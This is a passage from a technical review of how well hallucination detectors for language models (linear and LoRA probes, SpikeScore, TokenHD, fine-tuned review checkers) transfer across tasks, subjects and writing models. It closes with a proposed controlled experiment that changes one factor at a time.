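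Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also poor. The linear probe's AUC fell from 0.56–0.60 on the task it was trained on to 0.45–0.56 on the others. The drop is small only because the probe was already weak on its training task. The paper describes its results as "no better than random", which is a slight exaggeration because SAPLMA reached 0.65 in one pairing.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning. They also suggest detecting something narrower than hallucination in general, such as whether a model knows a given entity. They stress that their results do not prove that general detectors are impossible.

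### SpikeScore: questioning the model further

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, propose a remedy for this kind of failure. They noticed that a model which starts from a false answer tends to contradict itself under further questioning. Their method has three steps:

1. After the model's first answer, send it a series of follow-up prompts until the conversation contains 20 answers.
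2. Use SAPLMA, trained on one dataset, to give each answer a hallucination score.
3. Compute the SpikeScore, the sharpest bend in the sequence of scores.

For an answer with score Sₖ, the bend is |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|. Three consecutive scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 give a bend of |0.2 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.3, while scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.2. The method thus uses only how abruptly the scores change, not their level, which may shift from one dataset to another.

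Deng and colleagues trained on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversational questions and mathematics. The table gives the average AUC.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA alone | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.579 |
| InterrogateLLM, no training | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.683 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
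| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore does much better than SAPLMA alone, but a competing method, ICR Probe, does equally well on the smallest model. Training accounts for only part of SpikeScore's performance. With perplexity, which needs no training, in place of SAPLMA, it still reached 0.716 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.643 for perplexity alone.

The paper supports these results with a theoretical bound. Suppose correct answers have an average SpikeScore of 1. In a mixture of the test sets, hallucinated answers averaged more than 2, and the standard deviations were at most about 0.2 for correct answers and 0.5 for hallucinated ones. The difference between a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one then averages at least 1, with a variance of at most 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives

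P(the hallucinated answer scores higher) ≥ 1 / (1 + 0.29) ≈ 0.775

This probability is the AUC. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, three of the six measured averages fall below the bound, at 0.745, 0.765 and 0.772. The bound holds for the mixture on which the researchers measured the means and deviations, but not necessarily for each test set separately or for a new one.

SpikeScore would be awkward to use in a chatbot because it needs 19 more answers for every reply it checks. It also gives one score to the whole reply, so it can't show which name is wrong.

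### Probes on short answers, medicine and mathematics

Obeso and colleagues found much better transfer with probes that score single entities. They first tested transfer between long answers and short answers to trivia questions, using linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. When tested on short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on short ones. Probes trained only on short answers, which are far cheaper to label, stayed about 0.10 AUC behind long-answer probes when tested on long answers, however many training examples they had.

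They then tested their main probes on medical questions from HealthBench and mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, neither of which was in the training data. The table gives the AUC.

| Test set | Linear, Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | Linear, Llama-3.3-70B | LoRA, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
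| MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes did no worse on medicine, but little changed except the subject, since the same models wrote long answers and the same pipeline labelled the entities. The training data was unusually broad, with about 25,000 samples from five models on many topics, so a probe trained on films alone might not do as well.

Mathematics is a bigger change because the solutions contain no entities to score. The researchers instead tested whether the highest token score in a solution separated right answers from wrong ones. They take the result as a sign that the probes detect correctness more generally. Length could also explain it, since longer solutions have more chances of a high score and models may write longer solutions to problems they get wrong. A rule based on length alone would have been a useful comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did slightly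 better than the linear probe (0.852 against 0.845).

These results don't contradict those of Dubanowska and colleagues, because the experiments differed. Dubanowska and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token of a whole answer, using one dataset whose error rates varied widely between tasks. Obeso and colleagues trained on many topics and kept the same unit of detection and labelling pipeline for the medical test.

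### When another model writes the text

A probe can check another model's text if its own model reads that text first. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B), using that model's own answers, and tested every probe on the answers of all five. A probe's AUC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. The LoRA adapters' effect on a model's writing does not matter in this setup, because the model that carries them only reads.

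Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, although they also had more trainable parameters. Every probe did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models state correct facts that the smaller model reading the text never learned, so it can't distinguish them from made-up ones. Checking a leading chatbot with a small open model may therefore be unreliable, since the gap in size is much wider than any tested.

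Labelled data also transferred well between models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with scores differing by at most 0.02. A developer could therefore reuse published labels instead of paying for new web searches.

Lin and colleagues trained detectors on peer reviews into which Qwen3-32B had inserted errors, then tested them on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Detection F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But the new models used the same list of error types and edited the same kind of human-written review, so most of the text did not change. Switching conferences also made little difference. The largest detector's F1 on whole reviews was 0.90 when it was trained on NeurIPS reviews and tested on ICLR reviews, and 0.86 in the other direction.

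Four general-purpose fact-checkers, including models trained on textual entailment and on hallucinations in retrieved text, failed on the same reviews. Their accuracy was 0.51 or 0.52 on a set where about half the reviews were faulty. The checkers faced a new task and a new definition of what needs support, because a review mixes facts with opinions and its claims may depend on several sections of a long paper. By contrast, three Qwen models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on reviews had accuracies between 0.84 and 0.90.

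### A harder test or a failure to transfer?

A detector may score lower on a new model's text either because it learned patterns that no longer apply or because the new errors are harder for any detector to find. TokenHD, Min and colleagues' method, provides the data to separate these two causes.

A detector with eight billion parameters was trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, then tested on mathematics and two sets of programming problems, with solutions by either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second version was also trained on data from Gemini and from programming. The table gives the token F1 on faulty solutions, in percentages.

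| Writer and task | Trained on GPT-4o-mini mathematics | Trained on both writers and both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemini, mathematics | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Code-Elo | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 41.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemini, Code-Elo | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini, LiveCodeBench | 27.6 | 56.8 |

In the first column, changing the model that wrote the text seems to hurt the detector about as much as changing the task. But training on Gemini's mathematics raised the score on it by only one point (second column), so nearly all of the 23-point drop remains. Gemini's errors may be subtler, or their labels less consistent. On code, relevant training added 24 to 46 points, which means that the first detector had failed to transfer.

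Part of the gain on code may come from flagging more tokens. On correct Code-Elo solutions by GPT-4o-mini, the share of tokens that the detector wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to 5%. Min and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, training separate detectors and merging their weights, but the score on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics fell to between 41 and 50.

Gemini was the exception among the writers. The researchers report that the detector coped well with mathematics by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

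### Why new models look easier than new tasks

Detectors appear to transfer better across models than across tasks, largely because researchers change less when they test transfer across models. A new task usually brings new annotators, new rules, a different error rate and a different kind of evidence. All of these changed in SHAM-Bench, but almost none did in the five-by-five test, where Obeso and colleagues gave all five models the same prompts and labelled all the answers with one pipeline.

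The models may also resemble one another, since they learn from overlapping text. An obscure fact that one model gets wrong is often obscure to the others, so a probe that responds to obscurity would work on all the models.

Cross-model tests of probes report AUC, while SHAM-Bench reports F1 for fixed decisions. A detector could keep its AUC on a new dataset but lose most of its F1 because its threshold no longer suits the error rate.

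Where researchers changed only the subject, detectors did at least as well as they did on new models. The probes did no worse on HealthBench. In Xie and colleagues' dialogue experiments, which used the same prompts to define errors throughout, detectors trained on one model's errors did slightly better on other dialogue datasets than on other models' errors. New definitions of error and new error rates therefore seem to hurt detectors more than new subjects do, though no study has compared the three changes directly.

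### A test that changes one factor at a time

Such a study could be done for grounded dialogue. It would collect one chatbot's conversations about films and books, including its natural errors, label every entity mention for faithfulness, and train a detector on part of the data. Testing the detector on the rest would give a baseline, and each further test would change only one factor from that baseline.

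| Test | Conversations | Labels | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Films and books | Faithfulness | Chatbot A |
| New subject | Travel | Faithfulness | Chatbot A |
| New definition | Films and books | Factuality | Chatbot A |
| New model | Films and books | Faithfulness | Chatbot B |

Annotators should relabel the baseline replies under the new definition, so that the text stays the same. Chatbot B, the new model, should receive the same conversations and triples as Chatbot A. The same annotators should label everything. All replies from one conversation should go in either the training set or the test set, because the detector could memorise the answers if they were split between the two.

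Every row also needs a second detector, trained on the same number of examples from the new condition. The difference between the two detectors' scores on the same test is the transfer loss, and any remaining drop reflects a harder test. By this measure, TokenHD's transfer loss was about 1 point on Gemini's mathematics and 24 points on GPT-4o-mini's Code-Elo solutions, although its second detector was also trained on extra data from other conditions.

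The threshold should come from the baseline and stay fixed, as it would for a developer with no new labels. Reporting AUC next to precision and recall at that threshold would show whether the detector no longer ranks errors correctly or only needs a new threshold. The same table should include simple rules, such as flagging everything or flagging every name missing from the evidence.

The test sets also have to be large. An AUC of 0.85 measured on 200 false and 800 correct mentions has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.035, which is as large as most of the differences between models that Obeso and colleagues found. With 1,000 false and 4,000 correct mentions, the margin shrinks to about ±0.015. The real margins would be somewhat wider because mentions in the same reply tend to be right or wrong together.

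TokenHD's first detector scored 49 on a new task (Code-Elo) with text from a familiar model, and 41 on a familiar task (mathematics) with text from a new model. When both the task and the model were new, it scored 22.
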